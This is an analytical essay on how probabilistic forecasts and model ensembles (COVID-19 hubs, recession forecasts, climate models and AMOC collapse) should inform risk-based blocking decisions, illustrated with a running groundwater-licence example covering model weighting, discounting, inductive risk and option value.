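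The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with a university laboratory in April 2020, collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths up to October 2021. Their score penalised forecasts for ranges that were too wide or that missed the outcome. The benchmark was a naive forecast that repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen models beat it and nine did not. The best, an ensemble of all eligible forecasts, had 39 per cent less error than the naive forecast.

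Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise. But over the first four weeks, the naive forecast's error grew even faster than the models' error. Eleven models beat it at one week and 19 at four weeks, so a model can become less accurate at longer range and still be more useful than having no model.

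COVID-19 forecasts were worst when the epidemic changed direction. Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because they follow infections by several weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million case forecasts and found that their 95 per cent ranges contained the true number less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the combined case forecast did no better than a naive one at three and four weeks ahead. The US hub temporarily stopped publishing its longer case forecasts for similar reasons. A government deciding whether to impose restrictions most needs a forecast at the start of a wave, when these models were least reliable.

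### Report 9 and its 510,000 deaths

Epidemiologists typically forecast only a few weeks ahead and use scenarios for longer periods, as Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London explained in his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The most famous recent epidemic projection was a scenario, but many people read it as a forecast.

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour. It used a detailed simulation of households, schools and workplaces, in which 81 per cent of the population were infected and 0.9 per cent of those infected died. A rough calculation from these rates, for about 65 million people, gives some 470,000 deaths, close to the full simulation's result.

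The report called the absence of any response "unlikely", but it also used the words "we would predict". *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, a critique, quotes that wording and says that Ferguson repeated predictions on this scale to journalists. One account of the briefing called it "jaw-dropping". Within a week the government had closed schools and told people to stay at home. The number of people who then died cannot show whether the projection of 510,000 deaths was right, because that projection assumed no response.

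The report's scenarios for strict control are a better test, and there it projected too few deaths rather than too many. Under its main assumption about how fast the virus spread, and with all four of its main measures in place, it projected 8,700 to 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on when the measures started. About 48,000 people had died in England alone by 1 July 2020, judging from figures the Inquiry later published. Ferguson told the Inquiry that the epidemic was further advanced than his team had realised. The latest trigger they had modelled for starting the measures was 400 intensive-care cases in a week, and Britain had passed it by 22 March, before the full lockdown began.

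He also listed errors that made the projections too high. The team assumed that 4.4 per cent of infected people would need hospital treatment, while the true share in the first wave was nearer 3 per cent, and it overestimated how long patients would stay in intensive care. He stands by the main conclusion that hospitals would have been overwhelmed under milder measures. The report's figures support him, since even its best mild strategy needed eight times the available intensive-care beds, and a third of that demand would still have far exceeded capacity.

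The Inquiry then made a similar mistake with a different model. Its report's summary said that modelling "has established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated the certainty, and that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week as well as the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but maintained that the Inquiry's conclusion rested on all its evidence.

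### Predicting recessions

Some economic models make projections from past relationships between variables such as interest rates, spending and jobs. Others simulate how households and firms respond to a shock, and the simulated economy usually returns gradually to normal growth. Forecasters adjust the results using their own judgement, so their record reflects both the models and that judgement.

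*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares the average of private forecasts with recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts any year in which output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
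|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5.9 percentage points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The forecasts made in April of the year before were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Always predicting growth would have been right in 1,153. A gatekeeper that stopped payments whenever the April forecast showed a recession in the following year would have stopped them in eight cases of growth and five recessions, and let them through in the other 148 recessions.

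The International Monetary Fund did about as badly, missing 147 of the 153 recessions equally far ahead. A separate count in BNN Bloomberg (2019), which included economies as small as Nauru's, found that the fund was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they occurred. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack either the information to predict a recession or the incentive to do so, since a false alarm can damage their reputation. They lean towards a lack of information, because economists missed strong booms in much the same way. The Federal Reserve's stress tests don't need to predict when a recession will happen because they assume one.

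Some prominent errors since then have been false alarms. In October 2022 economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63 per cent on average, and none came. In April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, JPMorgan put the chance of a global recession that year at 60 per cent, and the International Monetary Fund cut its forecast for world growth from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent. By October the fund had raised its forecast to 3.2 per cent. A single year without a recession does not prove that the 60 per cent estimate was wrong. The fund's April forecast also assumed higher tariffs than those that followed, so its error did not come entirely from its models.

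### When the model is wrong and when its assumptions fail

A second American project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, measured both problems. It asked several teams for projections of up to a year under stated assumptions, such as vaccine uptake. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, found that new variants of the virus invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. They then scored the models only on the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality. Even then, the models were overconfident. The combined 95 per cent ranges contained the true number only about 79 per cent of the time, and a typical single model's ranges did so about 40 per cent of the time.

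A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because an assumption fed into it is wrong, and the remedy for a refused party depends on which. Suppose a water authority refuses a factory a licence because a model gives a 10 per cent chance that the aquifer will fail, assuming that farmers greatly increase their pumping. If the farmers do so and the water level still behaves quite differently from the projection, the model is wrong, and the authority should review every other refusal that relied on it. If the farmers never increase their pumping, the model may still be sound, and the authority can run it again with the real demand and reconsider this one licence.

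If a model is wrong, the modellers and whoever decided to rely on it should answer for it. Whoever chose an assumption is responsible for it, and sometimes could also have influenced whether it came true. For example, an authority that licenses farmers' wells has some control over how much water they pump, so it can hardly blame bad luck if their demand differs from what it assumed.

Because of this assumption, Model D's 10 per cent is the aquifer's chance of failing if the farmers increase their pumping. If there is a one-in-four chance that they will, and a 2 per cent chance of failure if they do not, the overall chance of failure is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 per cent. A gatekeeper with a blocking threshold of 5 per cent would grant the licence if it used the overall figure, but refuse it if it used Model D's figure without the condition.

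An authority could defend almost any bad model by blaming its assumptions. Hausfather and colleagues could test that excuse for climate models because the old papers listed the assumed forcings or gave enough detail to reconstruct them. Even after refusing the factory, the water authority can do a similar test by running its models without the factory, using actual rainfall and farm demand, and comparing the results with the levels in the wells. That would reveal some errors within a few years, but not an error about how the aquifer would respond to the factory's pumping.

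## What does it show when the models disagree?

The five groundwater models in the licence case disagree so widely that the method of combining their estimates determines whether the factory gets its licence. Suppose the water authority refuses any licence with more than an 8 per cent chance of aquifer failure, the point above which the expected loss exceeds the licence's value.

| Way of combining the five estimates | Chance that the aquifer fails | Decision at a threshold of 8% |
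|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 12.2% | Refuse |
| Median | 5% | Allow |
| Mean weighted after comparison with data | 6.3% | Allow |
| Highest estimate | 40% | Refuse |

An engineer could defend any of the four, and Model E accounts for most of the difference between them. It contributes 8 of the 12.2 points in the equal-weight mean, but only 2 of the 6.3 in the weighted mean. The median would be 5 per cent whether Model E's estimate were 11 per cent or 90. The weighted mean is sensitive to the weight given to Model E. If the modellers had set that weight at 10 per cent instead of 5, and reduced the others in proportion, the result would be just over 8 per cent and the factory would lose.

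### Why the runs differ

Some of the spread between model runs comes from natural variability. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, describe 14 runs of a NASA climate model that used the same intermediate emissions and differed only in their starting conditions. In two runs the Atlantic currents that warm Europe eventually shut down, and in the others they recovered. A better model might not remove this spread, because the real ocean may be just as sensitive to starting conditions. Enough runs will still show how often each outcome occurs in a given model.

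Another part of the disagreement comes from the settings that modellers choose for clouds and other small-scale processes. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues varied some of these settings in a single climate model. The eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, called climate sensitivity, ranged from less than 2°C to more than 11°C in versions that were about as realistic as other leading models of the time.

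The remaining spread comes from the models' structure, meaning the equations they use and the processes they include. Changing a model's settings will not make it account for a process it leaves out.

A water authority should find out why Model E's projection is so alarming before it decides how much weight to give it. If the cause is a setting, such as how easily water moves through the rock, a pumping test may narrow the range. If the cause is that only Model E includes a layer of clay that compacts when the water level falls, the authority should drill to see whether the clay is there. Averaging the five models would combine projections for an aquifer with clay and an aquifer without it, but the valley has only one aquifer.

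### Why a share of models is not a probability

Most climate projections use the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an "ensemble of opportunity", a collection of whatever simulations the centres had available. The models are not a random sample of all possible models, unlike the people in a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters, which can estimate how the whole country will vote because every voter had the same chance of selection.

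The centres also borrow from each other. American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models share one method of calculating how radiation passes through clouds, for example, and some centres enter several versions of the same model. If each version counts equally, those centres get more weight. In the groundwater case, if the teams behind Models D and E each entered a second version that gave the same answer as the first, the median would rise from 5 to 10 per cent and the authority would refuse the licence without any new evidence about the aquifer.

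Even models with no code in common may have similar errors, because their makers adjust them to match the same observations. Modellers often use those observations again to judge the finished models, which makes the test too easy. Errors can also cancel out. Katzenberger and colleagues note that in the newer climate models, errors in how much cloud there is partly offset errors in how much water the clouds hold, so the clouds' total effect on radiation looks more accurate than it should.

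For these reasons the spread of an ensemble may be too narrow. It may also be too wide if some of the models are bad. Two of the five groundwater models put the chance of failure above 8 per cent, but this does not mean there is a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 8 per cent. Katzenberger and colleagues suggest using at least five models, since error tends to fall quickly up to about that number and slowly afterwards. The licence case has exactly five, which is too few if two of them are near copies.

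Economic projections have the same weakness. Governments' advisers set targets using statistics from scenarios that combined models of the economy, energy and climate produce. Yet *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) describes these scenarios as an "unstructured, serendipitous collection of evidence".

### The hot models

Climate scientists had to confront openly how much weight to give each model when the results of CMIP's sixth phase, CMIP6, came out. The models' climate sensitivities ran from about 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous phase. Evidence from measured warming, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes pointed to a narrower range. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the true value was likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely between 2 and 5°C. But 18 per cent of the new models were above 5°C,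 according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), by scientists who had raised the problem in *Nature*. These "hot" models also tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly.

The IPCC had previously relied mainly on the plain average of the models, a practice known as "model democracy". For global temperature, it now instead combined a simple climate model, tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity, with three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched measured warming. This gave 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the plain average, depending on the scenario.

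The IPCC did this only for global temperature and sea level. Anyone who wanted to know about rainfall in one valley still had to use the raw models. Carbon Brief therefore suggests a simple filter based on the transient climate response, which is how much a model has warmed by the time carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled. Keeping only the models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2°C removes about 40 per cent of them and closely reproduces the IPCC's global result. The scientists would still use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

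Other climate scientists objected in a 2022 reply in *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues). It is also unclear how much a model's record on global temperature should count when the question is about something else. *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* tested this for other variables, including rainfall, and its abstract begins "It depends." A water authority that gave a groundwater model less weight because the climate model behind it ran hot might be correcting for an error that matters little for groundwater.

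Two papers then disagreed about which models are too hot. Both plotted each model's past warming against its transient response, fitted a line, and read off the response that matches observed warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used temperatures up to 2024 and estimated a transient response of 1.81°C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, first corrected for their estimate of how much natural variability had held back recent warming. They also used satellite measurements of the energy the Earth absorbs and radiates. Their range was 1.9 to 2.6°C.

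The British model HadGEM3, at 2.55°C, is above the first range but within the second. The Norwegian NorESM2-MM, at 1.33°C, is within the first but below the second. A gatekeeper that discarded implausible models would keep different models depending on which paper its engineers followed.

### What CMIP7 changes

The next phase, CMIP7, has so far changed the scenarios more than the evidence about sensitivity. Its highest scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues write in *Guest post* (2026) that cheaper renewable energy and climate policies have made the old top scenario implausible. A company that lost a permit because of a projection under that scenario would have good grounds to ask for a new projection.

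CMIP7 also requires centres to document their models in a standard form, which should make shared parts easier to trace. Its historical runs continue to 2021 instead of 2014, so modellers can test the models on seven more years. Many of the new models take emissions as their input and calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, which is more realistic but adds another step at which the models can differ. The organisers expected the first data by summer 2026 and encouraged centres to publish more widely by the end of that year.

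### Could the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. It moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen analysed sea surface temperatures for signs of instability and estimated that it would collapse around mid-century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

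Drijfhout and colleagues examined models that ran beyond 2100. Under high emissions, the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in all nine. Most models stop at 2100. For these, the team assumed that the circulation would later shut down if it had weakened to less than about 10 million cubic metres a second by then, as happened in every longer run where it fell that low. On this basis, the circulation would shut down by 2300 in 70 per cent of models under high emissions, 37 per cent under intermediate emissions and 25 per cent under low emissions.

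These figures are shares of an ensemble of opportunity, not probabilities, though *Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, 2025), a correction to the paper, calls them "likelihood estimates". The 70 per cent figure is also for the emissions scenario that CMIP7 has dropped as implausible. René van Westen, a co-author, is quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Collapse of Key Atlantic Ocean Current May Begin as Early as 2060* as putting the risk of passing a tipping point by 2100 higher, at over 90 per cent under high emissions and over 50 per cent under intermediate emissions. His figures are for the end of deep mixing in the northern Atlantic, which comes decades before the shutdown.

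The true risk may be higher than the tally of models suggests. The models omit the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland, and modellers may have tuned them to be too stable. Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* reports that a 2026 study, which adjusted the models using observations, projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51 per cent by 2100 under medium emissions. The IPCC's averages were 24 per cent for low emissions and 39 per cent for very high ones. According to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, Stefan Rahmstorf, another of Drijfhout's co-authors, said that he used to think the chance of a shutdown was perhaps 5 per cent and that it now looked like more than 50 per cent.

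Other specialists are not persuaded. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting of 61 experts on the question. They broadly agreed that the AMOC would weaken but disagreed about whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. They also agreed that statistical early warnings, the kind of evidence the Ditlevsens used, are not yet reliable enough to detect an approaching tipping point in the real ocean.

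Part of the dispute is about what counts as "abrupt". The IPCC calls a change abrupt if it takes less than about 30 years, and Drijfhout and colleagues say that the shutdown in their models is too slow to count. The IPCC could therefore be right that no abrupt collapse will happen before 2100 even if Drijfhout's team is right about a shutdown afterwards. Even after a shutdown, some overturning between the hemispheres could continue for centuries, according to Scharping's *The Ocean Circulation That Persists Even After a Key AMOC Component Fails* (2026).

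The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes two runs of one model by researchers at Utrecht University. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the Atlantic circulation survived 5°C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, which is close to today's rate, it collapsed at around 2°C. Two runs of one model prove little about the real Atlantic, but they give reason not to set an AI gatekeeper a fixed temperature limit and assume that anything below it is safe.

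### When agreement is evidence

A projection may be unsafe to use even when the models agree. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that agreement would show a projection was probably true if at least one of the models was probably right about it. But modellers do not choose ensembles in a way that ensures this. Agreement would also be evidence if the models were more likely to agree on the projection when it was true than when it was false. This may not hold when models share an error. If all five groundwater models omit the same crack in the rock, for example, they may agree that the aquifer is safe whether it is or not. Parker concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time had no special significance in general, though it could in particular cases.

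The weakening of the AMOC is probably one of those cases. Models agree on it, and it also has a physical explanation. Warmer, fresher water is less dense, so it sinks less easily. Keating notes that the IPCC has high confidence in the weakening because scientists understand this process, but low confidence in the models' figures for its size.

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues made a more radical criticism in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). They imagined a pond whose fish population follows one equation, and a modeller who uses a slightly different one. The modeller knows the starting population is uncertain, so he runs the model from many starting points and treats the results as probabilities. After a few steps these probabilities can be badly wrong, because the effect of the small error in the equation has grown. More runs do not help, since every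 run uses the wrong equation.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that this example has little bearing on climate science, because climate scientists mostly project long-term averages rather than the exact path of a chaotic system. Models' good record on global temperature supports them. But Frigg, Smith and Stainforth also criticised the official British projections of 2009, which gave probabilities of local climate change for squares 25 kilometres wide as far ahead as the 2080s. The projections' makers had estimated the structural error of their main model by comparing it with other climate models, but such a comparison cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The licence case, with its local rainfall and possible tipping point, is much closer to the British projections than to projections of global temperature.

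In 2007, Stainforth and colleagues argued for a more modest reading of ensembles, in which the range of results shows outcomes that nobody can yet rule out, and the full range of possibilities is at least that wide. On this reading, the authority cannot dismiss a 40 per cent chance of failure, but it also does not know that the chance is at most 40 per cent, or that 5 per cent is more plausible.

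### The case for weights

This modest reading leaves the range open to manipulation. If the authority must take equally seriously every model that it cannot rule out, a neighbour who opposes the factory can raise the top of the range by paying for one more alarming model. A developer can lower the bottom by paying for a reassuring one. Weighting the models is one way to limit the influence of those with little evidence behind them.

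The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) applies it to climate sensitivity. The modeller multiplies each model's initial weight by the probability the model gave to the data later observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Models A and E began with equal weights and ended at 0.30 and 0.05, so if the water authority's modellers used this method, the data must have been six times as probable under Model A as under Model E. The factory or its neighbours can check a claim like that, but nobody can check a modeller's impression that Model E seems extreme.

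Defenders of weighting can also point out that everyone does it, since even leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. Katzenberger and colleagues cite several studies in which weighting or selecting models improved results, including one for extreme rainfall in southern China. But they also note that how well a climate model reproduces the past is only weakly related to how much change it projects. Weighting also divides all the probability among the listed models, leaving none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

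Weights are therefore most trustworthy when the data test the process that could cause the harm. Records from a valley where nobody has yet pumped heavily can show which model handles rainfall well, but hardly which one is right about compacting clay. A low weight for Model E might just mean that it handles rainfall badly.

### Using a set of probabilities

An authority can keep every probability that the evidence allows instead of settling on one. The IPCC does something similar when it calls an outcome "likely", meaning that its probability is between 66 and 100 per cent. The simplest set for the factory would run from 2 to 40 per cent, which is too wide to be very informative. The authority can narrow it by considering only the weights for Model E that a reasonable person could defend, while keeping the weights of the other four models in their current proportions.

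| Weights for Model E that the parties accept | Chance that the aquifer fails | Compared with a threshold of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | 5.2% to 7.4% | Always below |
| 1% to 20% | 4.9% to 11.6% | Below or above, depending on the weight |

If the parties accept the narrower range of weights, they can agree that the risk is below the threshold without agreeing on how much weight Model E deserves. If some of them would give it as much as 20 per cent, the disagreement affects whether the risk is below the threshold, and a single figure of 6.3 per cent would have hidden that. The authority then needs a rule for acting on a set of probabilities, such as using the highest, or it can postpone the decision and drill to check for clay.

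Critics point out that someone still has to choose the limits of the set, and a supplier that wanted to justify more refusals could quietly widen it. But those limits are easier to argue about than a weight of exactly 0.05, because the factory only has to show that a particular weight is unreasonable, not prove which one is correct.

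## When does expected value justify a block?

The 8 per cent threshold in the licence case comes from the expected-value rule, which blocks an action when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the benefit. The break-even probability is therefore the benefit divided by the loss. The licence is worth £40 million and the failure of the aquifer would cost £500 million, so the threshold is 40/500, or 8 per cent. At the weighted estimate of 6.3 per cent, the expected loss is £31.5 million, and granting the licence gains £8.5 million on average. At the equal-weight estimate of 12.2 per cent, the expected loss is £61 million, so the authority should refuse.

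The rule counts a pound the same whoever gains or loses it. If the authority thought a pound lost by the farms mattered twice as much as a pound gained by the factory, the threshold would halve to 4 per cent and even the weighted estimate would lead to a refusal.

People usually defend the rule by citing its results over many decisions. If the authority granted 100 such licences, each with a 6.3 per cent risk, about six aquifers would fail at a cost of some £3 billion, while the licences would bring in £4 billion. But this defence holds only if the errors in the estimates roughly cancel out. A gatekeeper that uses the same five models for every valley could underestimate the risk in all 100.

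### Losses 30 years away

The 8 per cent threshold treats the £500 million as a loss in today's money. If the failure would cost that much in year 30, the authority has to discount it. Discounting divides a loss in year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, and so multiplies the threshold by the same factor.

| Discount rate | What £500 million in year 30 counts as today | Threshold | Decision on an estimate of 12.2% |
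|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £500 million | 8% | Refuse |
| 1% | £371 million | 10.8% | Refuse |
| 2% | £276 million | 14.5% | Allow |
| 3% | £206 million | 19.4% | Allow |
| 5.5% | £100 million | 39.9% | Allow |

The decision changes at a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent. It also depends on when the aquifer fails. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a failure in year 10 gives a threshold of 10.8 per cent instead of 19.4, and the factory would again be blocked. A gatekeeper therefore needs a projected date as well as a probability, and models may give similar values for one but different values for the other. If an economist has already discounted the £500 million and the software mistakenly discounts it again, the threshold will be far too high.

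Economists often take the discount rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which Pindyck (2013) writes in *Climate Change Policy* as *R* = δ + η*g*. Here δ is how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

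The British economist Nicholas Stern set δ close to zero, on the ethical ground that future people's welfare matters as much as ours, and set η at 1. William Nordhaus, an American economist who built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, used 1.5 per cent for δ and 2 for η to try to match the returns investors actually require. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of about 2 per cent and Nordhaus's give 5.5 per cent. This is much of the reason Stern put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide above $200 while Nordhaus put it at around $20 or less. A US government working group used 3 per cent as a middle value without claiming it was correct.

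Pindyck regards δ as a choice for policymakers, because economists have no special knowledge of what one generation owes another. That seems right, so the water authority's board should set the rate and answer for it. The board should also check whether the case for discounting applies to water. Part of that case is that future people will be richer, but water may also be scarcer. If the cost of replacing the aquifer's water rose by 3 per cent a year, the increase would cancel a 3 per cent discount rate, and the threshold would return to 8 per cent.

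### How sure is sure enough?

Every blocking threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed harm and that of a false block. In the licence case, without discounting, a false block forgoes £40 million. A missed harm costs £460 million (the £500 million loss less the £40 million benefit), which is 11.5 times as much. A threshold of *p* implies a ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 19 at 5 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. A supplier that ships a gatekeeper with a default threshold of 5 per cent has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false block in every case the software handles.

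Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this risk makes ethics part of science. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

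Three years later Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit them both. The scientist should instead tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each weigh the consequences.

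Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 6.3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 6.3 per cent, and must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that the objection was weighty and might refute his own view.

The more practical answer in Douglas (2000), *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that scientists make many of the important judgements before they have a probability to report. She describes a study published in 1978, in which scientists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to rats for two years and then examined the animals' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different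 numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they classified the slides by majority vote. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave the public exposed. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its rules.

Pathologists can often avoid this problem by examining slides without knowing which animals received the chemical. Here they could not, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver in other ways. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

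Brian MacGillivray rejected the argument from inductive risk as applied to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they put their results into a form that policymakers can use.

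Jeffrey's division of labour still suits a water authority, even if it cannot be complete. Modellers who report "6.3 per cent" rather than "safe" leave the board to set the threshold, and the board can use the same figure for a factory's licence and a village's. But the board also needs to know about the modellers' borderline decisions, such as the weight they gave Model E, because it cannot tell from the final figure what they were.

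### The value of waiting

An expected-value calculation that compares only "grant" with "refuse" leaves out the option of deciding later. Suppose that drilling for the clay that only Model E includes would settle whether that model is right. The modellers think there is a 5 per cent chance of clay. If the authority grants the licence now, the average gain is £8.5 million. If it drills first, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding no clay, in which case the risk of failure is about 4.5 per cent and the licence is worth £17.4 million. If it finds clay, it refuses the licence and loses nothing. The average gain from drilling first is £16.5 million, so waiting is better as long as the drilling and the delay together cost less than £8 million. Under the simple rule, the authority would have granted the licence at once.

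Economists call this £8 million the quasi-option value and trace the idea to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes it as the difference between what new information is worth if one has waited and what it is worth if one has already acted. If the clay starts to compact as soon as the factory pumps, learning about it afterwards is no use. The authority doesn't have to be unusually cautious for the argument to hold, because the £8 million comes entirely from averages.

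This argument requires the damage to be hard to undo. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a polluted lake whose trout may never return, even after the water is clean again, because another species has taken their place. If clear signs of trouble would appear in the aquifer before any lasting harm, the authority could grant the licence, drill to check for clay in the meantime, and withdraw the licence if it found any.

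A delay can also have irreversible effects. If the factory's owner has to wait two years, they may build elsewhere, and the authority would lose the whole benefit. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) compares the quasi-option value with a similar concept that economists use for postponing investments. The owner has their own reasons to wait before spending money on a plant that the authority may later shut down.

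Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about ignorance that further information cannot resolve. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives with time or from separate research, whatever the authority decides. But some facts about an aquifer emerge only when someone pumps it, and in that case a small trial licence would be more useful than a delay. An authority that refuses a licence "pending further evidence" should therefore be able to say what evidence it is waiting for and when it expects to have it. If it cannot, the factory may reasonably treat the delay as a refusal.

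### When the worst cases dominate

These calculations use a loss of fixed size. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when nobody can say how large the loss might be. The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If each possible disaster is ten times as costly as the one before but 20 times less likely, it adds half as much to the sum, and the total soon approaches a finite limit. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

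A distribution has a "fat tail" when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compares two distributions for climate sensitivity that he chose to match at moderate values.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
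| 4.5°C | 15 in 100 | 15 in 100 |
| 6°C | 6 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| 10°C | 14 in 1,000 | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 8 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 billion |

These two curves are hard to tell apart from observations, because they differ only where there are none. Yet warming of 10°C is 20,000 times as likely under the fat-tailed curve as under the other. His figures look high against the IPCC's narrower 2021 range, but his reasoning about tails does not depend on them.

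Weitzman argued that fat tails are normal when people have to learn from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and allowing for that doubt fattens the tails. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer, and concluded that the amount society should pay to protect itself against catastrophe has no upper limit. He called this result the "dismal theorem". Assuming that consumption can never fall below some floor, such as 1 per cent of today's, gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on the floor, and nobody knows where to set it.

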